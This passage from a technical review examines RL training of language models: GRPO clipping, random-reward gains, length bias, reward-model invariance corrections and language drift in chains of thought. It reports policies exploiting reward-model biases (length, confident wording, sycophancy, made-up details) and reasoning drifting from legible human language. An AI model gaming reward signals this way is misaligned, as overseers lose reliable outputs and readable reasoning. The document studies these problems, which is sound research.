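where A is the advantage and "clip" limits ρ to the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push upward once its probability has risen by 20%. A token with a negative advantage gets no further push downward once its probability has fallen by 20%.

If a token's probability is 0.01, clipping stops upward pushes at 0.012 and downward pushes at 0.008. If its probability is 0.9, clipping stops downward pushes at 0.72 but never stops upward ones, because their limit of 1.08 is higher than any probability can be. The pushes would otherwise cancel, but clipping removes some of the downward pushes on very likely tokens and none of the upward ones, so likely tokens tend to become even more likely.

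To test this, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in the code. In two other set-ups, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch led to a single update, which keeps ρ at 1. With clipping, random rewards increased code reasoning and accuracy. Without it, they produced no reliable gain in 650 steps, and runs with different seeds went up or down by chance, as expected under neutral drift. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but they present clipping as the explanation in the 2026 revision.

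Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained the same model with closely matched settings and found that accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens. They also calculated that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

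That calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part averages to zero. The total of n independent random pushes grows roughly with √n, while the total of n pushes in the same direction grows with n. If clipping always pushed the same way at a seventeenth of the unclipped part's typical strength, its total would match the unclipped part's after about 290 (17²) updates. Shao and colleagues trained for at least 300 steps. The training results, however, vary so much between runs that neither paper settles whether clipping causes the gain in accuracy.

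Both papers agree that clipping changes behavior. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They prove that without clipping, the change in entropy depends on how concentrated the policy already is. With two possible outputs, small random updates reduce entropy on average when the more likely output has a probability below about 0.82 and increase it when the probability is higher. If two teams use the same uninformative reward, one could therefore end up with a more varied model than the other because only one of them used clipping.

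### Had the model seen the test?

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rise in accuracy to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

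They then generated new arithmetic problems, such as long expressions with fractions and powers, that no model could have memorized. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, rewards for correct answers improved it steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same idea and hypothesizes that uninformative rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

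The evidence that Qwen had seen the test is strong. The arithmetic experiment is less conclusive about random rewards, because its problems differ from MATH-500 in kind and difficulty as well as in being new. Memorized answers could explain why a change in behavior raised the score, but not why the behavior changed, since a random reward does not favor recalling an answer over calculating one.

A low starting score makes the gain look larger than it is. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the untrained model with different prompts, varying the template, which is the fixed text that developers put around a question to mark it as part of a conversation.

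| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with Qwen's template | 50.6% |
| Untrained, with four worked examples | 61.6% |
| Untrained, with no template | 69.0% |
| After training with random rewards | 70.8% |
| After training with correct rewards | 78.5% |

The last two rows are based on gains reported by Shao and colleagues, under slightly different testing conditions. Still, training with random rewards brought the model to about the level it could already reach without the template. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent gain is adaptation to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raise a similar objection to claims that reinforcement learning improves reasoning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one prompted with worked examples, which require no training.

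### Does it take a strong model?

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination is neither necessary nor sufficient for random rewards to help, and that they help models that are already good at the training problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved under random rewards, while the smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much. On harder competition problems, that Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B improved early in training, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated. The Llama comparison is imperfect evidence against the contamination explanation, because Chen and colleagues also report that the model's base and its teacher both show signs of MATH-500 contamination.

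Chen and colleagues' mathematical explanation covers only part of this pattern. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are right. With correct rewards, the right responses together score n(G − n)/G above the group average. The paper calls the loss of this advantage under random rewards "damage", and shows that its expected size is also n(G − n)/G. With 16 responses, the expected damage is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so strong models lose less. But it is also 1.75 when only two are right. And since the expected damage equals the whole advantage, the right responses have no advantage on average under random rewards. The formula helps explain why training is smoother when a model is nearly always right, but not why accuracy should rise.

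In a September 2026 experiment, Mao, Yu and colleagues (*Probe with Participation Trophies*) separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it trains on. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and a later one trained on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. Each version generated a fixed set of responses to arithmetic problems, and each version was then trained on each set, with identical random rewards. The table shows the change in accuracy, averaged over 16 runs, in percentage points.

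| Who wrote the responses | Earlier version's gain | Later version's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later version gained more than the earlier one even when both trained on the earlier version's responses, so the share of right answers among those responses can't explain the difference. Memorization can't fully explain it either, because Mao and colleagues had generated the problems themselves.

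Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept an instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, no run exceeded 23%. The improvement seems to have required a cue for mathematical reasoning, but not an actual problem.

Mao and colleagues therefore propose random-reward training as a probe of abilities that a model has but doesn't reliably use. They prove that the reward reveals nothing about which answers are right. If someone replaced the answer key with a different one, the training runs would have exactly the same distribution. With ordinary on-policy training, they found three stages in the development of OLMo-2:

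- Early in pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped much.
- At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average, but random ones by only 4.3.
- Shortly afterward, random rewards raised it by 26.8 points on average.

Four of the eight runs behind the last figure ended between 59% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. Across 12 saved versions from this later period, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three of them. This instability may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit in OLMo2, although they also used harder problems. It also makes the best run a poor measure of the probe. Picking that run requires knowing the answers, which brings back the information that the random reward removed.

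Random updates can evidently make some models answer more often in a way they already could but seldom did. Whether this happens depends on the model, the prompt and the seed. Nobody has yet shown why this change should favor better answers on average, or how much clipping contributes to it.

### How GRPO can prefer long wrong answers

GRPO's treatment of length is a clearer case of a preference that comes from the algorithm, because it follows directly from a formula. Standard GRPO sums the training signal over a response's tokens and divides by the number of tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the update depend on length even when the reward doesn't.

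Suppose a group contains two right answers and two wrong ones. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1.

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | 1 | 0.010 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.010 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

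Suppose two wrong answers earn the same reward, but one is a tenth as long as the other. Because the algorithm divides each answer's advantage by its length, each token of the short answer gets ten times the penalty. Training therefore pushes the policy away from short wrong answers more strongly than from long ones, and among right answers it favors short ones. If we treat the advantages as fixed, the average update is exactly the same as if the algorithm skipped this division and used the advantage divided by length as each answer's reward. That reward can differ between answers that the checker scores the same.

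To remove this preference, Liu and colleagues divide by a constant instead. Their version, Dr. GRPO, also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems with each version. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same.

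Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some separate support. In its experiments with a related fine-tuning method, training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise explains that training only on right answers should shorten responses and training only on wrong ones should lengthen them.

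The size of the effect depends on the algorithm and on how often the model answers correctly. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is usually modest in GRPO because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. It describes a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that calculates the probability ratio for a whole response and clips far more tokens.

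When DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training, many researchers took it as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. But some of the growth under GRPO may come from the division by response length. Liu and colleagues don't deny that longer reasoning can help, and responses also lengthened under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of the same length and the division is harmless.

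### Testing an algorithm for built-in preferences

These cases show that training can favor one output over another even when the reward scores them equally. Dividing by length biases the average update, so developers can find the bias by reading the formula. The effect of clipping also depends on how many updates the software makes from each batch, and it disappears when there is only one.

Training with random rewards could serve as a control for claims about what a model learns from a reward. If code reasoning becomes as common under random rewards as under rewards for correct answers, its increase is poor evidence that rewarding correctness favored it. The control needs several seeds because Mao and colleagues' runs differed so much. It also needs the same KL penalty as the main experiment, because with an exact penalty, the starting model is the best policy whenever the reward is uninformative.

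Even a well-run control with random rewards would not reveal the preference for long wrong answers. When a coin toss sets the reward, short and long responses both have an average advantage of zero, and dividing by length leaves that average at zero. The preference appears only when the reward depends on whether the answer is right. To detect it, researchers have to keep the real reward and change the algorithm, as Liu and colleagues did.

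## Should a reward be made to ignore wording, length and format?

Learned reward models often give higher scores to long answers, certain layouts or confident wording. Developers have tried to remove these preferences by training reward models to ignore such features or by correcting their scores afterward. If this works, outputs that differ only in those features receive the same reward. Supporters argue that this removes easy ways to raise the reward without improving the output. Critics reply that training may then exploit some other feature, and that the usual tests can't detect this.

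### Small preferences under strong optimization

When the KL penalty is weak, a policy may adopt a habit almost completely even if it barely raises the score.

Current reward models have such preferences. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) audited Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features they tested, 10 raised the score even though a language-model judge counted them against the answer. Those 10 included triple spaces between words and made-up supporting details.

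Policies can exploit preferences like these, as the spread of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments showed.

### Twenty-eight changes that shouldn't matter

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured how reward models react to irrelevant changes. They took RewardBench, which pairs a better answer with a worse one, and altered its prompts and answers in 28 ways. A reward model passes if it still scores the better answer higher. This is fairer than requiring identical scores, because some changes make both answers slightly worse. For example, putting ten quotation marks on each side of an answer might justify a lower score, but doing this to both answers shouldn't change which is better.

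Some of the changes follow a template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, including typing errors, paraphrases by a language model, and five rounds of translation into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects. In computer code, one change adds the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs.

The team tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench. Accuracy fell substantially across models and types of change, in many cases below the 50% expected from guessing. Changes designed to mislead usually caused the largest losses, but everyday noise also caused large ones. Of the seven models that score each answer separately, the one most accurate on the original benchmark was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes.

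A reward model can learn to judge mathematics solutions by their format instead of their correctness. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the right solution always has its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always has it under the heading "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%.

A policy wouldn't necessarily exploit these particular weaknesses, since few policies would misspell a third of their words. Still, the tests show that features unrelated to quality can determine which answer scores higher.

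### Pulling the scores of paraphrases together

To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues trained it on each answer y together with a paraphrase ỹ. If s is the answer's rating in the training data, the training minimizes

(r(x, y) − s)² + α (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term teaches the model to predict the rating. The second penalizes any difference between the model's scores for the answer and its paraphrase, weighted by α, which is usually 10. Suppose the rating is 3, and the model scores the answer 3.2 and the paraphrase 2.6. The first term is then 0.04 and the second 3.6, so training mostly reduces the gap between the two scores. Too large an α would push the model toward giving every answer the same score.

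The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of this model and one trained only on the ratings, on both the original and the altered pairs.

| Subset of RewardBench | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With paraphrase term, original | With paraphrase term, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
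| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, where the answers differ in subtle ways, the paraphrase term reduced the accuracy gap between the original and altered pairs from 16.6 to 8.7 points. But more than half of this reduction came from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs, while accuracy on the altered pairs rose by only 3.6 points.

On Safety, which tests whether a reward model favors refusals where they are appropriate, accuracy on the original pairs fell from 84.6% to 78.9%. Accuracy on the altered pairs also fell, and the gap between the two narrowed only because accuracy on the original pairs fell more. Wu and colleagues suggest the lack of explicit safety examples in the training data as a possible explanation, but the data also lacked explicit code and mathematics, and accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs rose. Adding the paraphrases as extra training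 examples, without the penalty for unequal scores, lowered accuracy on the original Safety pairs to 79.8%, so the penalty may account for little of the drop.

Oddly, the training helped least with paraphrases on two subsets, Chat Hard and Reasoning. The loss from paraphrasing went from 6.6 to 6.4 points on Chat Hard and rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on Reasoning. The average loss from all other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points on Chat Hard and from 21.9 to 16.6 on Reasoning, and Wu and colleagues emphasize this wider robustness. One possible reason for the weak result on paraphrases is that some of them blurred the small difference that made one answer better, since nothing guaranteed that they kept the exact meaning.

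The reward model with the paraphrase term chose better outputs than the standard one, despite its lower accuracy on the original pairs. Each reward model picked one of 64 answers to a prompt, and a language model compared the two picks. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the chosen answers. The reward model with the paraphrase term won up to 59% of comparisons, and stricter control for length didn't change the overall result. However, the judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had also written the paraphrases, and no people rated the outputs.

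### A separate head for length

Length needs different treatment from wording, because a longer answer usually says more. *ODIN* (2024) gives a reward model two output heads on one shared network and trains the sum of their scores to predict which answer people preferred. Training also makes the length head's score correlate with length and keeps the quality head's score uncorrelated with it. Developers discard the length head after training and use only the quality head as the reward. The quality head doesn't need to reward length, because the length head can account for people's preference for long answers during training.

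*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) objects that methods like this treat the relationship between length and reward as linear. A score can depend on length even if the two are uncorrelated. For example, if answers of 100, 200 and 300 words got quality scores of 0, 1 and 0, the correlation with length would be zero, but a policy could still raise its reward by always writing 200 words.

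### Teaching what should matter as well as what shouldn't

A reward model trained only for invariance may stop reacting to differences that matter, as robust image classifiers did. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, therefore also train for sensitivity to those differences. A language model lists the qualities that should determine an answer's score, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to score the better version higher.

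One way to train a reward model to ignore length and style is to match two answers with an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. Neither answer addresses the question, so neither should score higher, and the label trains the model to score them equally even when their length or style differs.

This method needs a language model to identify the relevant features, but it doesn't need a list of irrelevant ones, which would be hard to complete. It also assumes that what the reward model learns from unrelated questions carries over to ordinary ones. Srivastava and colleagues report that it raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, including a gain of 13.2% on Safety. So the loss on Safety that Wu and colleagues found doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of invariance, although the two training recipes differ in other ways. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal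 Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) takes a related approach to length, using generated pairs of responses to separate content quality from verbosity.

### Subtracting one feature

Developers can also correct a finished reward model, which is cheaper than training a new one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analyze this approach and make the main case against it. The correction starts from an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and answers. A regression on this set estimates how much each feature φᵢ, such as length or expressed confidence, contributes to the score. If the weight on length is g, the corrected reward is

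r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g × length(y)

For example, if each additional 100 words raises the score by 0.3 when the other features stay the same, the correction subtracts 0.3 per 100 words. Rerunning the regression on the audit set then gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

However, length may contribute differently to the scores of a policy's outputs than to the scores of answers in the audit set. In one simulation, the reward contained both a feature and its square, so the feature's estimated weight depended on which answers were in the audit set. With the same reward model and starting policy, a correction based on typical answers lowered the true reward by 0.10, while one based on answers with unusually low values of the feature raised it by 0.14.

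### How removing one bias can strengthen another

Even a perfect estimate for length can lead to changes in other features. Suppose a reward adds up length, confidence and quality with weights a, b and w. The features are measured in standard deviations and follow a normal distribution in the starting model's outputs. Length has a correlation ρ with confidence, and quality has none. At the exact KL optimum, average confidence has then shifted by

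(b + ρa) / β

The term ρa appears because rewarding length also changes traits that correlate with length. Removing the length term from the reward changes average confidence by −ρa/β. If hedging makes answers longer, ρ is negative and average confidence rises, because the reward no longer encourages hedging as a side effect of encouraging length.

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can add to the effect. If length and confidence vary independently with unit variance and have weights of 2 and 1, the reward's standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24, and the effective weight on confidence is about 0.45. After the correction removes length, the standard deviation is 1 and the effective weight on confidence rises to 1. That is more than double, although the reward model's own weight on confidence hasn't changed.

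Lamparth and colleagues call the result reward bias substitution. The correlations it depends on do occur. They examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the author were on average about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A reward for short answers could therefore also favor sycophantic ones.

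### Why a fixed audit set can't confirm success

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot tell a successful correction from a harmful one using any score based only on the audit set, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every answer. Their proof uses three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality, with quality as the true reward. The original reward adds all three, and the correction removes length. The features are independent in the audit set.

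The proof then pairs this reward model with four starting policies that differ only in how length correlates with the other features. The table shows the correction's effect at β = 1, in standard deviations.

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome in the paper's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
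| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit answers, their scores and their true rewards are identical in all four rows. Any test that uses only these data must give the same result for every row, though quality rises in two rows and falls in the other two.

"Substitution" here means any change in the average of another irrelevant feature, including a decrease. In this example, confidence falls. Quality also falls, because longer answers were slightly better in the starting model, not because confidence fell. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise instead, and the proof would still hold.

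The theorem also does not rule out audit scores being useful predictions. Wen and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, trained ten reward models and measured how good a policy each one led to. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy quality when the reward model only selected outputs, and 0.61 when it was used to train a policy. If the audit answers come from the starting policy, an auditor can estimate the effect of training by weighting each answer by exp(r/β). That estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy concentrates on answers the starting policy rarely gives.

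According to a companion theorem, measuring irrelevant features and true reward in the outputs of the policies with and without the correction is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but few developers take those measurements. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough evidence to confirm success. Twelve showed that policy outputs improved, but not what happened to a stated list of other features.

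### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To look for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general requests. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value, and trained for 600 steps with β = 0.02.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
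|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The largest penalty shortened responses by a sixth compared with no penalty (λ = 0), but the policy answered far fewer open questions correctly, and its stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. The penalty caused this damage, since accuracy and confidence hardly changed at λ = 0. The evidence of overconfidence at λ = 4 was borderline statistically significant.

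The policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. The gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and the loss of accuracy accounts for 15 of those points. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as a shift of optimization pressure from length to confidence, but they didn't test whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in the new outputs. They argue that it probably was, because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower and a length penalty discourages hedging.

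The 95% confidence interval for open-question accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Sycophancy did not change significantly, despite its link with short responses in the Reddit data. Miao and colleagues (2025) used a similar penalty with other models and described a different side effect, overly cautious refusals.

Most importantly, a length penalty makes the reward favor short answers rather than ignore length. If the reward model gives two equally good answers the same score but one is 100 tokens longer, the longer one earns eight points less at λ = 8. The penalty would make the reward indifferent to length only if it exactly offset an existing preference for long answers, and this reward model's preference was weak. At λ = 8, the policy's responses became shorter than they had been before any training. The experiment therefore fits the trade-off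 view, since details and hedges take up tokens and the penalty reduces the reward for each added token. It provides little evidence about a reward that ignores length.

### Tests closer to indifference

In another set of tests in the same paper, more directly relevant to invariance, Lamparth and colleagues applied two published corrections to five reward models and used each corrected model to select the best of several answers.

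*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects for length by fitting a curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracting it from the scores. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, this reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the five models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones.

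Differences between prompts can produce this result. Suppose difficult questions get longer answers and also higher scores. The curve then rises with length, so subtracting it penalizes the longer of two answers to the same question, even if its length did not raise its score. This correction improved the selected answers for two reward models and worsened them for two others. On grade-school math problems, the accuracy of one model's selections fell by 3.6 points.

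The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, compares long and short answers to the same prompts. It finds the average difference between them in the reward model's internal representation and removes that direction. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.103 to 0.035. For four of the five models, the answers selected after the correction won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons against the original selections. On the mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers rose by 3.6 points for one model and changed by no more than 0.2 points for the other four.

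The remaining model was the only one that had slightly favored shorter answers before the correction, and its corrected selections won only 46.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Some developers of recent reward models had already curated their training data to reduce length bias, and Fein and colleagues observed that this can go too far. Some of the resulting models did worse at scoring a correct but wordy mathematical solution above a wrong but concise one.

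The correction that came closest to making the reward indifferent within prompts thus did well in most cases, which supports invariance. But these tests selected answers from a fixed policy instead of training a new one. They also didn't measure confidence or sycophancy, so they can't show whether another bias grew.

### What length and format do once the reward ignores them

Average length can change even if the reward ignores it, as the earlier case of long right answers showed. In the example with normally distributed features, if the corrected reward gives weight b to confidence and none to length, average length at the KL optimum still shifts by ρb/β, because training favors confident answers, which tend to differ in length from the rest. With ρ = −0.3, b = 1 and β = 2, answers become 0.15 standard deviations shorter on average. Among equally confident answers of equal quality, lengths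 keep the distribution they had in the starting model. A change in average length is therefore weak evidence that a correction has failed.

The closest real example is the run without a penalty, whose reward model only weakly favored long answers. Average length rose from 192 to 204 tokens, although a limit of 256 tokens per response left little room for growth. Larger shifts are possible when the KL penalty is weak or absent, because length could then drift or change in response to GRPO's division by response length.

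There is less evidence about format. Wu and colleagues judged the quality of the selected and fine-tuned outputs, but didn't count how often they contained lists, headings or particular phrases. Their results suggest that a less sensitive reward model can lead to better answers, but don't show whether the formatting stayed the same, became more uniform or varied from run to run.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

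A decisive experiment would train policies on three versions of one reward: the original, a version that ignores length differences between responses to the same prompt, and a version with a length penalty. It would need several seeds for each version and starting models from at least two families, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another. Researchers would then need to measure length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy in the policies' outputs, and to measure accuracy with a method that doesn't share the reward model's criteria.

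If accuracy fell and confidence rose only under the length penalty, the cause would be rewarding brevity. If the length-invariant reward had the same effects, the substitution argument would apply to invariance too. To confirm that this reward was invariant, researchers would have to check its scores on the trained policy's outputs as well as on the audit set. They would also need to compare the spread of the rewards before and after the correction, since a change in scale can give the other features more weight.

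When a correction lowers quality, Lamparth and colleagues recommend also testing one that subtracts only part of the length term. If removing half of it improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If every partial correction also lowers quality, length probably carried real information about quality, and rescaling the correction can't prevent the loss from ignoring it.

Averages alone can mislead, because a policy that writes 50 words half the time and 350 words the other half has the same average length as one that always writes 200. Comparisons must also account for judges that favor long answers. *ODIN* does this by running many training configurations and comparing the best evaluation score each method achieves at a given length. Even then, the experiment could rule out substitution only among the features researchers measured.

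## Reasoning text that the reward never reads

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the largest case in everyday use of a reward that ignores part of an output. The checker grades only the final answer, so the reward ignores the chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes first. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it follows a tidy derivation, a mixture of two languages or a string of odd words.

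People want this text to be legible, meaning that a reader can follow it, and faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A text can have one quality without the other.

### Agents that drifted away from English

Researchers first saw the problem in small models and called it language drift, in which a model that starts from human language comes to use it in ways people don't. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied it with a guessing game. A speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one, and a listener tried to pick it. Both earned 1 for success and −1 for failure. The two agents usually trained together, so the reward depended on whether the listener understood the message, not on whether a person would. After training, people took the listener's place. The table shows their success on pairs of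 similar scenes, where guessing gives 50%.

| Speaker | With its trained partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| English captions only, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| English captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reward chooses among 20 captions from a frozen model | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that began with English captions lost much of its English during reward training, and one of its messages starts "it is camping camping". A KL penalty restored most of the grammar but lowered success with the partner by three points, and people still understood the speaker less well than before that training. They understood the messages best when the reward couldn't alter the captioning model at all.

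Messages in fluent English can also drift from their ordinary meaning. In another test, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written. When training adjusted only this choice, the partner picked the right scene 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When both agents' image networks could adapt as well, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, and the partner still picked the right one. The two agents had given an ordinary sentence a private meaning, which Lazaridou and colleagues call pragmatic drift.

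### Reasoning that changes language

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a reward for language consistency on a 7-billion-parameter model that also mixed languages. The mixing got steadily worse during training without the reward. Adding the reward kept the language stable, with comparable results in mathematics and slightly lower results in coding.

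*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) shows how far this can go. After ordinary GRPO on Korean school mathematics, Korean made up 0.3% of the words in a model's responses. One remedy was to replace the reward with

r_total = r_correct + λ × (share of words in the target language)

This reward and two other interventions each brought the share of Korean to between 82% and 88%.

Models probably mix languages partly because it improves their accuracy, not only because of drift. In *Think Natively* (2025), removing the consistency reward made a small multilingual model more accurate, and it then responded to every question in English. If a model reasons better in English, a reward for right answers indirectly favors English, whereas neutral drift would not favor the best-resourced language. The choice of language is therefore a poor example of behavior the reward leaves unconstrained, and the accuracy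 lost by correcting it is weak evidence of how much would be lost by correcting odd wording within one language.

### How Sullivan and Koller measure drift

In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller gave language drift a formal definition. Let P(z, y | x) be the probability that people would write the reasoning z and the answer y in response to the prompt x. Nobody can calculate this distribution, but it serves as a fixed reference point. The drift of a policy π is

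LD(π) = average over prompts x of KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

A divergence in this direction depends mainly on which texts the policy has largely stopped writing, and very little on what it writes instead. Suppose people solve a problem in two ways, equally often. One policy writes the first solution 99.9% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Another writes gibberish half the time and each solution a quarter of the time. Everything the first policy writes is readable, but its drift is 2.76 and the second policy's is only 0.69, because the measure counts a loss of variety as drift.

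### What the three theorems establish

The first theorem, mentioned at the start, is that drift can grow without limit while expected reward never falls. The proof blends the starting model with a policy that always writes the text people are least likely to write and then gives the right answer. When the starting model's share of the blend falls to one in a thousand, nearly everything people write is a thousand times less likely than under the starting model, and drift has risen by about log(1,000), or 6.9.

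The theorem concerns only what the reward permits, so it is also compatible with reasoning that never changes. The proof would hold even if the blend converged on a single well-written solution, because the measure would still go to infinity.

The policy in the proof gives the right answer after a meaningless text, which a real model may be unable to do. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyzes a task where the model can't do this. The model sees arrows that form two separate chains and has to name the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. It can't find the end in a single step, so even a reward that depends only on the final token can teach it to work along the chain, provided the training data are suitable. Such a reward constrains what the text has to accomplish, but any symbols that accomplished the same thing would get the same reward.

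According to the second theorem, drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite upper bound, as long as the model's fit to the training texts never gets worse. A model that fits those texts can't make them arbitrarily improbable. But the bound may be far too high to matter, because it includes the largest ratio between the probability that people write a text and the probability of that text under the training distribution. If people write a text with probability 10^−50 and its probability under the training distribution is 10^−60, the bound is at least about ten billion.

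An exact KL penalty also limits drift. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum from the earlier section can reduce any output's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β). Drift can therefore rise by at most 1/β, which is 2 at β = 0.5 and 1,000 at β = 0.001. The first theorem concerns training without such a penalty.

The third theorem, which has the most worrying interpretation, is that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't keep reasoning close to human language without giving up performance. If they are right, optimization would trade away a quality that the reward ignores.

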